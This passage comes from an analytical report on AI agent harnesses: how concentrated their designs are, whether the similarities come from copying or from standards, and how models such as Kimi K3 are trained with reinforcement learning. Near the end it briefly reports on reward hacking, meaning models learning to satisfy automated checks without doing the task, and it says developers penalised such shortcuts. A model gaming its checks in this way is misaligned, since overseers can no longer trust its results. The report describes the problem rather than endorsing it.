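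Some of the variety comes from differences in what the systems are for. All five systems in Rombaut's sample that rely on containers are what Rombaut classes as benchmark agents, which run for long stretches with nobody watching. Programs that work alongside a user can ask for permission instead. Systems with the same job may therefore be more alike than the sample as a whole.

The studies also define isolation differently. Hu reports that 17% of the 70 projects have none, while Barbaste and colleagues report none in five of the eleven harnesses (45%). Hu counts running a command in a separate process as isolation, and puts 45% of projects in that group. Barbaste and colleagues would count many such systems as having no isolation. Hu's percentages here are approximate, because 45% of 70 is 31.5 projects.

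Studies can give the same product opposite labels. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. A sandbox that is available but off by default would fit both descriptions. Barbaste and colleagues also found no code-editing tool of its own in the June version of OpenClaw, but Grootendorst, reading the October version, lists it among four harnesses that can all edit code. Either OpenClaw gained the ability in between or the two used different criteria. Anyone who wants to use such labels to settle a forecast needs written rules for classifying cases like these.

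### How concentrated the designs are

Hu's tables are large enough to apply the measures of concentration. For subagents, 21 of the 70 projects have none, 13 have a coordinator that hands out work, 12 start subagents through a tool call, and 9 let subagents start their own subagents. The remaining 15 fall into four groups of 5, 5, 4 and 1. The squares of the eight counts add to 902, so the effective number is 70² / 902, or 5.4. The same calculation can be done for context and tools.

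| Part of the system | Categories | Most common design | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents | 8 | No subagents | 30% | 5.4 |
| Context | 7 | A mix of several methods | 27% | 5.3 |
| Tools | 8 | A registry to which developers add tools | 34% | 5.4 |

None of the three is close to 50%. Two different projects picked at random have the same subagent design only 17% of the time. By these figures, there is no dominant design.

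However, these numbers depend partly on the categories. The effective number can't exceed the number of categories, which is eight for subagents and seven for context. Relative to that maximum, context is slightly more evenly spread than subagents, even though its effective number is lower. Broad categories can also hide differences. For example, 19 projects use the most common context design, "hybrid", but two hybrids may combine quite different methods.

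Merging categories has a much bigger effect and can produce a dominant design from the same projects. Of the 70 projects, 49 have some form of subagents. Sorting projects only by whether they have them raises the largest share from 30% to 70% and lowers the effective number from 5.4 to 1.7. For context management, 67 of the 70 projects do more than rely on the context window alone. Counting those as one design gives a largest share of 96% and an effective number of 1.1.

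The eleven harnesses can be split more finely in the same way. Barbaste and colleagues report that nine of them support subagents, but they also describe six patterns, and the eleven systems are spread widely across them. Aider, mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no subagents in their core, though Pi offers them as an add-on. Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes form a group that uses registries or separate programs. OpenHands and OpenCode run subagents as parallel sessions. Mistral Vibe, Codex and Claude Code each have their own pattern. The effective number of patterns is 11² / 25, or 4.8.

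| Sample | Systems with any subagents | Effective number of subagent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, 70 projects | 70% | 5.4 (of 8 categories) |
| Barbaste and colleagues, 11 harnesses | 73%, or 82% with Pi's add-on | 4.8 (of 6 categories) |
| Rombaut, 13 programming agents | 38% | 2.4 (of 6 categories) |

Most systems among both the 70 projects and the eleven harnesses have subagents, but they organise them in many different ways. The two studies therefore disagree about subagents mainly because they compare systems at different levels of detail.

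The agents differ substantially in how they use subagents. Mistral Vibe's main agent waits while a single subagent works, and its only kind of subagent is for exploring code. Codex can start a subagent for every row of a spreadsheet file and collect the results, and it can pass on all of the parent's conversation or only the last few turns. Claude Code gives subagents an exact copy of the parent's system prompt so they can reuse the cached part. In Hermes, a subagent starts with no history, can't have any tool its parent lacks, and by default can't start subagents of its own.

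Rombaut's sample differs because of which systems it includes. Only five of the 13 systems start subagents, and each uses a different mechanism. The effective number is low because the other eight (62%) all count as one design, "none". But the five with subagents have the most GitHub stars, with 86% of the sample's total. A forecast about "most agent systems" and one about "most leading agent systems" could therefore have opposite answers on the same data.

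Researchers also classify the same systems differently. Hu puts Codex and OpenClaw in one category, as systems whose subagents can start further subagents, but Barbaste and colleagues separate them. Barbaste and colleagues group OpenCode with OpenHands, while Hu separates them. Some of this disagreement may reflect new versions, since OpenHands was rebuilt between the two studies. Still, a difference between two studies in the share of systems assigned to a category is not evidence of a trend.

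### What eleven systems can show about the rest

The small samples add further uncertainty. If the eleven harnesses were a random sample from a large population, finding subagents in nine of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 95% for the population's share, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. Even a feature that all eleven have, such as the absence of a framework, would only imply a share of at least 74%. For Rombaut's seven plain loops out of 13, the interval is 29% to 77%, so the sample is too small to establish whether that design has a majority.

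Barbaste and colleagues ran into this problem. In the first edition of their study, which covered eight systems, the two largest were also the two with built-in sandboxes for all three major operating systems, and the researchers wondered whether size was the reason. The pattern disappeared when they added Hermes, with about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode, with about 578,000, because neither has an operating-system sandbox.

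The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they assume random sampling and none of the three studies sampled at random. Rombaut removed near-duplicates, Barbaste and colleagues chose for variety, and Hu found many projects by following links from others. These methods are useful for discovering which designs exist but much less useful for estimating how common each one is. A larger sample chosen the same way would narrow the intervals without correcting the bias.

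An assessor could avoid the sampling problem by naming the population in advance and examining every system in it. If the population were just these eleven harnesses, the share with subagents would be 82%, with no sampling error. If it also included the 15 others that Barbaste and colleagues list, the share could be anywhere from 35% (if none of the 15 had subagents) to 92% (if all of them did). Reading the code of the eight open-source ones would narrow that range. For the seven closed ones, the assessor would have to rely on documentation and observed behavior.

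## Finding out why the designs are alike

Developers may build similar agent systems because they solved the same problem separately, because they copied one another, or because they agreed on a standard. A forecaster needs to know which, since each cause implies something different about future systems. If teams keep arriving at a design without seeing each other's work, the problem probably has few other good solutions, and new teams will probably arrive at the same design. If most teams copied one popular product, the design may be good or merely fashionable, and the copies may change when the original does. A standard can last as long as it is hard to abandon, but it covers only the parts of a system that it describes.

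The reason the designs are alike affects how probable a forecast looks today, but not whether it comes true. In the specimen forecast, a copied design counts as much as an invented one.

### Three harnesses with opposed philosophies

Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, looked for the cause of the similarity in the history of three open-source programming harnesses whose developers started from very different ideas. Deep Agents, from LangChain, came with nearly everything switched on, including planning, subagents, summaries, memory and permissions. Pi had four tools and a base prompt of about 300 tokens, and its developers left the rest to extensions. DSH, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, consists of about 230 plugins, and even its agent loop is a plugin that users can replace in a settings file. Dai read one fixed version of each harness and followed the commits,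 the saved changes that make up a project's history.

Deep Agents' developers have removed their base prompt and the built-in instructions on using tools. They also took the planning tool out of the default setup, so it now comes only with the profile for one model.

Pi has been gaining features its developers once rejected. Its session format now reserves a place for subagents, and the project contains two versions of compaction. The developers also dismissed special guidance for individual models, but they now maintain a 2,998-line program that generates a catalogue of models' quirks. The loop is still small, but the repository around it has grown to about 146,000 lines.

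DSH started out near the middle partly because it used Pi's work. One of its adapters for calling models depends directly on a package that Pi's developers publish.

Dai finds five elements in all three harnesses.

| Shared element | Deep Agents | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop that no developer competes on | Uses the loop in the LangGraph framework | One file of 796 lines | A 515-line program that users can swap out |
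| A session record that keeps old entries | Compaction changes only what the model sees, but recovery after a crash rewrites messages | A summary is a new entry that marks where replay starts | A log of events, with a check that everything the model saw can be rebuilt from it |
| Model quirks stored as data | A profile for each model | A generated catalogue | Settings, plus a lookup while the program runs |
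| Context revealed in steps | An index of skills, whose full text the model reads when needed | Command-line tools with README files | Short descriptions, each with a stated cost in tokens |
| Defined places for extensions | Middleware, storage backends and model profiles | Events and registries | Named services that a plugin can replace |

These elements are broad. The first row groups a small loop, a replaceable loop and no loop together because none of the three developers tries to win users with the loop. That is a similarity in business strategy as much as in architecture. The session record is closer to a shared architectural feature, although Dai says Deep Agents has only part of it.

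Dai attributes the similarities to a mix of parallel discovery, imitation and reuse. Pi's developers wanted a record that would survive a crash, while Deep Agents' developers wanted to stop saving the whole list of messages at every checkpoint, which used a lot of resources. Dai counts this as parallel discovery. Both teams also adopted AGENTS.md, a conventional name for a project's file of instructions to agents, which Dai attributes to imitation. DSH reuses Pi's package as a dependency.

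Dai argues that the conclusion doesn't require independence, only that the same designs recur under the same pressure. This is enough for builders, who mainly want to know what works. Forecasters also need to know whether the designs arose independently, because two teams with different motives may still have seen each other's code, and both projects are public.

The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. Both teams moved against principles they had advertised, which is hard to explain as fashion. However, Dai picked the cases because they were far apart, and a harness picked for having almost no parts can hardly change except by adding some. Some movement towards the middle would be likely even without a common design. A better test would also follow harnesses that started in the middle to see whether they stayed there.

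Dai also found similar faults in different harnesses. Shared faults could be useful evidence because nobody copies a bug on purpose. In Deep Agents, a file path that begins with two slashes gets past a rule against deletion. Pi can misclassify a temporary "too many requests" error as a full context window and trigger a compaction that permanently overwrites the history. In both cases, two parts of the program are written for different forms of the same value. But programmers make that mistake in all kinds of software, so a few hand-picked examples are weak evidence about agent systems in particular, and Dai presents them only as illustrations.

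### The record that none of the three keeps

None of the three harnesses keeps a session record that an outsider could verify without trusting the harness that wrote it. Pi's records are ordinary files that the program can change. DSH can reconstruct what happened, but an auditor would have to trust its log. Dai expects harnesses to differ on this next, because developers at a terminal don't need such a record, while banks or hospitals might.

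Dai calls this a dimension without convergence. By the measures of similarity, though, three systems that all lack a part are alike in that respect until one of them builds it. Dai discloses a personal research interest in verifiable records, which is a reason for some caution about how much weight this absence gets. The systems do differ in sandboxing. DSH refuses to run a command it can't isolate, Deep Agents offers isolation in some setups, and Pi has none.

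Three cases are so few that, even if Dai had drawn them at random, a feature found in all three would be compatible with a share as low as 44% in the wider population, by the Wilson method used above for the eleven harnesses. Dai fixed the nine dimensions of comparison before reading closely, but took the five elements from Deep Agents and Pi while reading them, and then checked the elements against DSH. That check is weak for the element about model quirks, because DSH uses Pi's code there.

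Dai worked alone, using AI agents to find passages of code and then checking each claim by hand. Dai read DSH less thoroughly than the other two. Barbaste and colleagues had studied Pi a month earlier, and their description includes all five elements. Dai is preparing a larger study with blind, repeated classifications, which would show how much the results depend on who reads the code.

### What changed in one quarter

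Barbaste and colleagues had already studied eight of their eleven harnesses in April 2026 and kept those versions, so they could compare the same projects three months apart. Claude Code was an exception because they had no source code for it newer than March. The comparison could therefore show other developers adopting designs from Claude Code, but not Anthropic adopting designs from them, which makes Claude Code look more like the original than it may be.

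Hooks are the clearest case of copying. A hook is a command that the user writes and the harness runs at a set moment, such as before every file edit. Codex now uses exactly the same names for its hook events as Claude Code. Any names would have worked, so an exact match points to copying. Mistral Vibe has hooks at similar moments, but it calls them `before_tool` and `after_tool` where Claude Code has `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`. Its developers may have borrowed the idea or thought of it independently.

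OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format, so the same plugin can work in both. Codex gained an importer that finds a user's saved Claude Code sessions, converts them to its own format and offers to translate the settings. The importer is needed because the two companies store sessions differently, and although it makes it easier for users to switch, it does not make the two architectures more alike.

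Some developers acknowledge their sources. Comments in Hermes's code credit OpenCode for its way of matching text in edits, Codex for its approvals, OpenClaw for a prompt and Goose, another open-source harness, for its context hints. Other copying leaves no trace in code. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness whose developers tried ten others by hand and adopted some of their choices, without recording versions or dates. Someone who read only the finished program could easily mistake those choices for independent discoveries.

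Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a distinctive feature now keeps its lead for only weeks. Two snapshots about 90 days apart can't show this, because a feature that spread between them could have done so at any point in the quarter. Some of their counts also mix two populations:

- Plan modes, in which the agent can read files but not change them, went from two to all four of the big model companies' harnesses. This is a real spread within a fixed group.
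- The ability to restore files to an earlier state went from one harness to three, but two of the three, OpenCode and Hermes, only joined the study in July.
- Deferred loading, in which the model sees a tool's full description only when it needs the tool, also went from one to three. Codex adopted it during the quarter, but Hermes was again a new entry.

Hooks spread furthest. Barbaste and colleagues describe them as a distinctive feature of Claude Code in April, and by July nine of the eleven harnesses had them. Among the original eight, this would be a rise from one to six. Yet those eight became less alike on this point, as the sum of squared shares fell from 0.78 to 0.63. When almost no harnesses have a feature, the group is already nearly uniform, so the feature's spread makes it less uniform at first. All eight would have needed hooks to end up more alike than they were in April.

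### Which findings lasted

Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three observations from April. The first was the link between size and sandboxes mentioned earlier. The second was that harnesses supporting many companies' models can use only the features that all the models share, but Hermes, Pi and OpenCode turned out to use each model's special features by keeping separate settings for each. The third was that protocols for connecting agents serve only outside programs such as code editors, but by July OpenHands could run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside itself to do the work.

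Only the third revision came mainly from a change in the products. The first two came from looking at more systems, and the researchers might have made them in April with a wider sample.

From this experience they distinguish inventory claims from structural claims. Inventory claims, such as how many tools a harness has or which features each version has, go out of date within weeks. In one quarter Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe from 35,600 to 63,000. Structural claims held up much better. Those about the kinds of loop, the seven subsystems, the absence of agent frameworks and the absence of embedding search over code were all still true at the end of the quarter.

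The distinction is useful because a forecast about 2028 should rest on structural claims where possible. But one quarter is a short test, and structural claims are easier to identify afterwards. In April, for example, the researchers also took the link between size and sandboxes to be structural.

Barbaste and colleagues also describe the similarities they found in April as mostly independent rediscovery, which is difficult to establish. Anthropic published four articles of advice on building agents between December 2024 and September 2025, and the harnesses largely follow that advice. Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether it shaped the designs or just described what already worked. They also write that LangChain independently arrived at conventions such as SKILL.md and AGENTS.md when it built Deep Agents. Two teams could each think of keeping instructions in a file, but they are very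 unlikely to choose the same unusual filename by chance.

Dates can rule out some cases of copying. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) dates the start of the OpenHands repository to March 2024 and of Claude Code's public repository to February 2025. The first OpenHands loop therefore can't be a copy of Claude Code's public release, although OpenHands' current plugin format does come from Claude Code. The Codex and Pi repositories began in April and August 2025, late enough for their developers to have tried Claude Code first. An assessor would have to compare dates for each feature, because a project's first commit gives only the earliest possible date for anything in it.

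### Agreed standards

Standards are the third cause of similarity. Five matter for the harnesses in these studies, and each covers a connection between an agent and something outside it. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, ACP for Agent Client Protocol and A2A for Agent2Agent. The counts come from Barbaste and colleagues, except the AGENTS.md count, which combines their descriptions with Dai's.

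| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer | Harnesses, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | A folder with a file of instructions for one kind of task, headed by a name and description, with optional scripts | When to load the instructions, and whether to ask the user first | 9 |
| MCP | The messages between an agent and a separate program that offers tools or data | Which tools to offer the model, and what needs approval | 8 |
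| AGENTS.md | The name of the file that holds a project's instructions to agents | How much of it to load, and when | At least 6 |
| ACP | The messages between an agent and the program that runs it, such as a code editor | The loop, tools and memory | 6 |
| A2A | How agents from different makers find each other and hand over tasks | How each agent does its task | 1 |

Hooks would have a count of nine, but they have no agreed standard. Codex and Claude Code share their event names, while Gemini CLI has eleven events of its own and Pi has about 33. Most of the harnesses have therefore converged on hooks at the component level described earlier, but not at the interface level.

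The count for ACP is also uncertain. Barbaste and colleagues say that six harnesses support it, but their table of protocols shows only five and lists the sixth, Gemini CLI, under A2A alone. Six of the eleven harnesses (55%) support SKILL.md, MCP and ACP together if Gemini CLI is included, but only five (45%) do if it is not, so whether a majority supports all three depends on how Gemini CLI is classified.

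In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to take over such standards from the companies that created them. Its first three projects were MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md from OpenAI and the Goose harness from Block. It added A2A in August 2026 and SKILL.md, under the name Agent Skills, on October 22. On that day the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed ten projects, which did not include ACP, and in a separate announcement it reported having 305 member organizations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

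Figures for wider adoption are large but measure different things. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports more than 70 agent platforms, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations for Agent Skills. The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* (May 2026) reports more than 110 million downloads a month for MCP and more than 60,000 open-source projects for AGENTS.md. One developer can account for many downloads or installations, so none of these numbers gives the share of agent systems that follow a standard.

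Adoption figures for one population are poor evidence about another, as A2A shows. More than 150 organizations back it, and the big cloud providers have built in support, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Yet only one of the eleven harnesses, Gemini CLI, supports it. Companies use A2A to connect agents across supply chains and financial services, while programming harnesses mostly start their own subagents and have less need to find agents from elsewhere.

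A standard can also begin as copying. Anthropic developed skills for Claude Code and launched them in October 2025. Within weeks, outside developers had written loaders that let Codex, Cursor and OpenCode use them, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. The nine harnesses with skills therefore show that nine teams thought the format worth supporting, including some with the resources to build their own, but not that each team arrived at it independently.

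### Whether a shared interface freezes the design behind it

Every skill published in the SKILL.md format makes the format harder to abandon. A developer who dropped it would lose access to a million existing skills, and one who changed it would risk breaking them. The format also favours loops in which the model chooses its next step, because the model has to notice a relevant description and decide to read the rest of the skill. It would be of little use in a fixed pipeline like Agentless.

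So far, though, the shared interfaces have left developers a lot of freedom. The nine harnesses with skills can all use the same skill folder. Eight of them put only the skills' names and descriptions in the prompt and load the full instructions later, but OpenClaw loads the full instructions at the start. Claude Code can activate a skill when the model touches a certain kind of file, and OpenClaw leaves out skills that need a program the user hasn't installed.

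ACP is the best example of an interface that leaves developers free to design what is behind it. OpenHands can hand its work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI because all three accept the same messages, and a developer could rewrite their loops, memory or subagents without changing OpenHands. The standards have had little influence inside the harnesses. Of the nine harnesses that can coordinate several agents, only OpenClaw uses one of the standard protocols to communicate with its own subagents. Dai likewise finds that published protocols fully cover just one of the five shared elements, the places for extensions.

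The interfaces also change. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the version of MCP from July 28, 2026 breaks with earlier ones. It replaces the opening handshake of a session with direct discovery and makes the protocol stateless, so a server needn't remember earlier requests. Two harnesses that both "support MCP" may therefore support different versions. The skills specification had no version number when Anthropic donated it, according to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), so nobody could state which version a harness supported. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases.

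Whether this amounts to a dominant design depends on the definition. For Murmann and Frenken, shared interfaces are enough even when the parts behind them vary, and SKILL.md, found in 82% of the eleven harnesses, passes 50%. But Anthropic published the standard in December 2025, so it can't meet Anderson and Tushman's four-year condition before the end of 2029. Since the specimen forecast doesn't mention interfaces, agreement on MCP and SKILL.md would count towards it only if the resolution criteria treated them as part of the architecture.

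### Galton's problem

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and found that certain customs tended to occur together. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have inherited their customs from a common ancestor or borrowed them from neighbours. If so, Tylor had counted the same case several times. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

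*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a common architecture from five agent harnesses: Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenHands CLI. But Qwen Code is a fork of Gemini CLI, so its developers started from a copy of that code. Where the two still agree, they count as one piece of evidence, and the five harnesses represent at most four separate designs. The researchers also added to the agreement by splitting, merging or renaming components until each matched something in all five.

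If we count any two harnesses as related when one has a documented borrowing from the other, the eleven harnesses of Barbaste and colleagues reduce to six lineages. Codex, OpenHands and OpenCode have each taken something from Claude Code or can read its files, and Hermes has borrowed from Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, so these six harnesses form one lineage. The other five (Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Pi, Aider and mini-SWE-agent) each stand alone.

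The loss of evidence can be larger than that. It can be estimated with the earlier formula for partly similar designs, N = 1 / (sum of pᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ). Each system has a weight p of 1/11, and Zᵢⱼ is now the correlation between two systems' choices, from 0 if the developers chose separately to 1 if one always follows the other. If the six relatives always choose alike and the other five systems choose separately, the sum is (6² + 5) / 11², and N is 121 / 41, or about 3. An average over the eleven systems is then only as reliable as an average over about three independent ones, because the six relatives carry more than half the weight.

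The last column of the table shows the effect of this on the estimate for a feature that all eleven harnesses have. It gives the smallest share of a wider population that could have the feature and still be compatible with that result, at 95% confidence. The figures again come from the Wilson method, so they are rough.

| Assumption | Effective number of independent systems | Smallest compatible share |
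|---|---|---|
| All eleven chose separately | 11 | 74% |
| The six relatives' choices have a correlation of 0.5 | 4.7 | 55% |
| The six relatives always choose alike | 3.0 | 43% |
| All nine harnesses with skills always choose alike | 1.5 | 28% |

If copying within the family of six were complete, even finding the feature in every system sampled would not show that most systems in the wider population have it. Counting each lineage once, instead of each system, partly reduces this problem. If six lineages all had the feature, the result would be compatible with a share of 61% or more.

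Shared origins have to be traced separately for each feature. Codex took its hook names from Claude Code, but not necessarily its sandbox, and the two sandboxes differ. The nine adopters of SKILL.md count as one case because the format has a single origin. None of the documented borrowings concerns the absence of agent frameworks, but Anthropic's published advice could have influenced every team. The number of independent origins for that feature is therefore between 1 and 11, and the exact figure can't be determined from the source code.

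Larger samples have the same problem. If the sixteen OpenClaw relatives among Hu's 70 projects always had the same design, the 70 would provide only about as much information as 16 independent projects. Popular copies would also distort a population chosen by GitHub stars. Claw Code, a community project that rebuilt Claude Code's architecture in other programming languages, collected about 100,000 stars within days. Adding it to a list of leading systems would raise measured similarity, although its developers set out to reproduce an existing design.

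Relatedness can also raise or lower the probability that a majority of systems will adopt a design. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the eleven harnesses a 40% chance of adopting some design by the end of 2028. If the developers decide independently, the chance that at least six adopt it is 25%. If the six related harnesses all follow one leader, the chance is 40%, the same as the leader's own chance of adopting it, because those six are enough for a majority. If each harness instead has a 60% chance, the probability of a majority is 75% with independent decisions and 60% when the six follow a leader. A forecaster who finds that most systems copy one product should therefore spend less time counting the copies and more time studying what that product's developers plan to do.

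## Checking the models: multimodal input and reinforcement learning

Two parts of the specimen forecast, multimodal input and reinforcement learning, concern the model rather than the harness, so an assessor has to rely on what developers publish. Published information is usually enough to check inputs, because customers need to know what they can send. It is less useful for checking training, which the companies with the strongest models describe only in outline.

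The table covers seven models from 2026. Kimi K3, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private.

| Model and developer | Inputs | How images entered the training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Text, images | Not disclosed | Yes, method not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | Text, images | Not disclosed | Yes, apparently including computer use, method not disclosed |
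| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Text, images | Unclear | Probably, as for Fable 5.1 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Text, images, video | "Native", with an image encoder trained from scratch | Yes, on general, agentic and coding tasks |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI | Text, images | Through further training of a text model, Kimi K2 | Yes, on text and images together |
| KAT-Coder-V2, Kuaishou | Text, images unclear | Unclear | Yes, separately in five domains |
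| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Text, probably no images | Probably not at all | Unclear |

Five of the seven models (71%) definitely take images, and they come from three of the five developers (60%). The table has no model from Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so neither share is an estimate for the whole field. The entry for GLM-5.2 is inferred from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which gives image-benchmark scores for four of the five rivals it compares with K3, but none for GLM-5.2. The source for Opus 5.5 is *GPT-6 Astra*, a model comparison page from the computer-vision company Roboflow.

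The answer also depends on whether "multimodal" covers outputs. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text as the model's only output, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that Claude outputs only text. If the forecast required a model to produce images as well, neither model would meet it.

An agent system may never send images to a model that can take them. Mini-SWE-agent passes on only the text that shell commands print, so a multimodal model inside it works like a text model. By contrast, Moonshot describes K3 editing a game's code, looking at a screenshot of the result and editing again. The specimen forecast requires only that the system be "built from" a multimodal model, so both systems would count.

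Reinforcement learning is harder to check. OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, credits it alongside other kinds of training but doesn't explain how it was done. Anthropic's summary of Fable 5.1's training mentions "rigorous post-training" without naming a method. The same document has a section on cheating in reinforcement learning environments and another on computer-use environments, so outsiders can tell that Anthropic uses them. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the earlier Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found no meaningful differences between the training summary for Fable 5.2, which came out in November, and those for earlier models.

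### What "native" means

Developers often call models "natively multimodal", but the term doesn't always mean that training included images from the start. Moonshot uses it for K2.5, which it made by training the existing text model K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. K3's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the language model can process, was trained from scratch by next-token prediction, according to arxiviq in *Kimi K3*. That doesn't establish when the rest of the model was first trained on images.

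According to jianyuh's (2026) reading notes on the K2.5 paper, adding many images late in training can disrupt a model's language ability, and K2.5's developers avoided this by mixing images in earlier. The developers also found that the model could learn to use image tools from text-only examples, in which short programs stood in for operations such as cropping a picture. Adding human-designed examples with real images made the model generalise less well. So even a model with strong visual skills may have had little visual training at some stages, and an assessor can't tell from its behaviour how it was trained.

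### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

Reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the model can attempt tasks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes one that simulates an online shop for computer parts. It has an isolated space for the agent to work in, a database of customers and orders, tools for searching and changing the database, tasks with written criteria for success, a program that assigns tasks and reports rewards, and a log of everything the agent does. Ritchie and colleagues used it to test finished models, but built it so that developers could also train models in it.

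In one task, the shop has to recall a product, and the agent must list the customers who ordered it in August 2025. The agent needs to look up the product's ID, search the orders for that ID and report the customers' names. Each attempt is a complete session of the agent loop. Two of the tested models, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium, skipped the lookup and put the product's name where the ID belonged.

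When an attempt ends, an automatic check turns the result into a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the shop, a second language model graded the answers against human-written criteria, so the check could be wrong.

One widely used way to learn from the rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each reward r with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage, A:

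Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries the recall task four times and only the first attempt succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Attempt | What the model did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the ID, then searched | 1 | 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73 |
| 2 | Searched with the name as the ID | 0 | −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58 |
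| 3 | Searched with the name as the ID | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Looked up the ID but left out a customer | 0 | −0.58 |

The update then makes the tokens the model wrote in attempt 1 more likely and those in the other three less likely. Training usually skips the tool results, because the model didn't write them. The method also limits how far each update can go. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token had a probability of 10%, training doesn't reward raising it above 12%, or lowering it below 8% if the token's advantage is negative.

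If all four attempts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can do only some of the time.

The method is also crude, since every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Attempt 4 began with the correct lookup, but the update makes that lookup less likely too. These errors partly cancel out over many groups because correct lookups appear more often in successful attempts.

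### Where the recipes differ

Moonshot trained K3 in stages, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which draws on the K3 technical report. Reinforcement learning produced nine separate models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Each problem had a token budget, and answers that exceeded it received a reward of −1, which taught the lower-effort models to be brief.

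Moonshot then combined the nine models into one by distillation, training a model on the outputs or evaluations of other models. The final model attempted tasks itself, and whichever of the nine specialized in that domain and effort level scored each token. If the specialist assigned a token twice the probability that the final model did, the token received a positive reward. This gives much finer feedback than one reward for a whole session.

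KAT-Coder-V2, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, was trained in a similar way. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes training experts separately in five domains, including web programming and web search, then distilling them into one model that also learned from its own attempts. The report came out in March, four months before K3, so Moonshot could have seen it. In Moonshot's earlier *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), by contrast, one model learned planning, perception and tool use together. Two similar methods aren't enough to show that the industry has settled on one, especially when OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs.

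The environments take a lot of engineering. Moonshot created about 51 million isolated machines while training and testing K3. It first used containers, but some agents crashed the operating system that the containers shared, so it switched to small virtual machines. A machine can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model, so Moonshot built software that pauses one in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. The software can also copy a finished machine so that the check can't disturb the original.

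A model may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Some of K3's tasks were to produce faster programs for graphics chips, and the check penalised shortcuts such as storing earlier inputs or computing less precisely. In a web development task, the model earned nothing if it faked the finished site. Models can learn different habits from different checks, so two models trained by "reinforcement learning" may have little else in common.

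### Training a model inside a harness

During reinforcement learning, the model works inside a harness that sets the tool names, the request format and which parts of the record remain visible. The model learns to succeed under those conditions and may do worse under others, so its developer has a reason to keep the harness unchanged, and other harness developers have a reason to copy it.

Moonshot, for example, trained K3 with all its earlier reasoning kept in the record, and warns that its output "may become highly unstable" if a harness leaves some of that reasoning out. The same can happen if the user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. Moonshot recommends a harness known to be compatible, such as its own Kimi Code.

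K3 is tied to one rule about the record, however, not to Kimi Code as a whole. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, it scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, which has far fewer parts but keeps adding to the record without shortening it. A model can evidently also do well in a competitor's harness. On another benchmark, SWE Marathon, Moonshot ran K3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 35.

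One reason may be that Moonshot didn't train K3 in a single harness. Codepointer explains that the training software is a set of adjustable modules for tools, prompts, context, memory and subagents, which Moonshot can arrange to reproduce Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw or Hermes. Moonshot used different arrangements for different groups of tasks. The KwaiKAT Team likewise lists generalisation across harnesses among the directions in which it expanded training.

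Raschka suspects that a leading open model such as GLM-5 would perform as well as GPT-5.4 does in Codex if it had a similar harness, but he also thinks that training a model for a specific harness usually helps. The successors to these models scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in the shell (82.7 for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code and 83.4 for GPT-5.5 in Codex), but GLM-5.2 was far behind on DeepSWE, at 46.2 against 67.0. A good harness therefore doesn't always close the gap, though these scores don't show how much of the gap is due to harness-specific training and how much to a stronger model.

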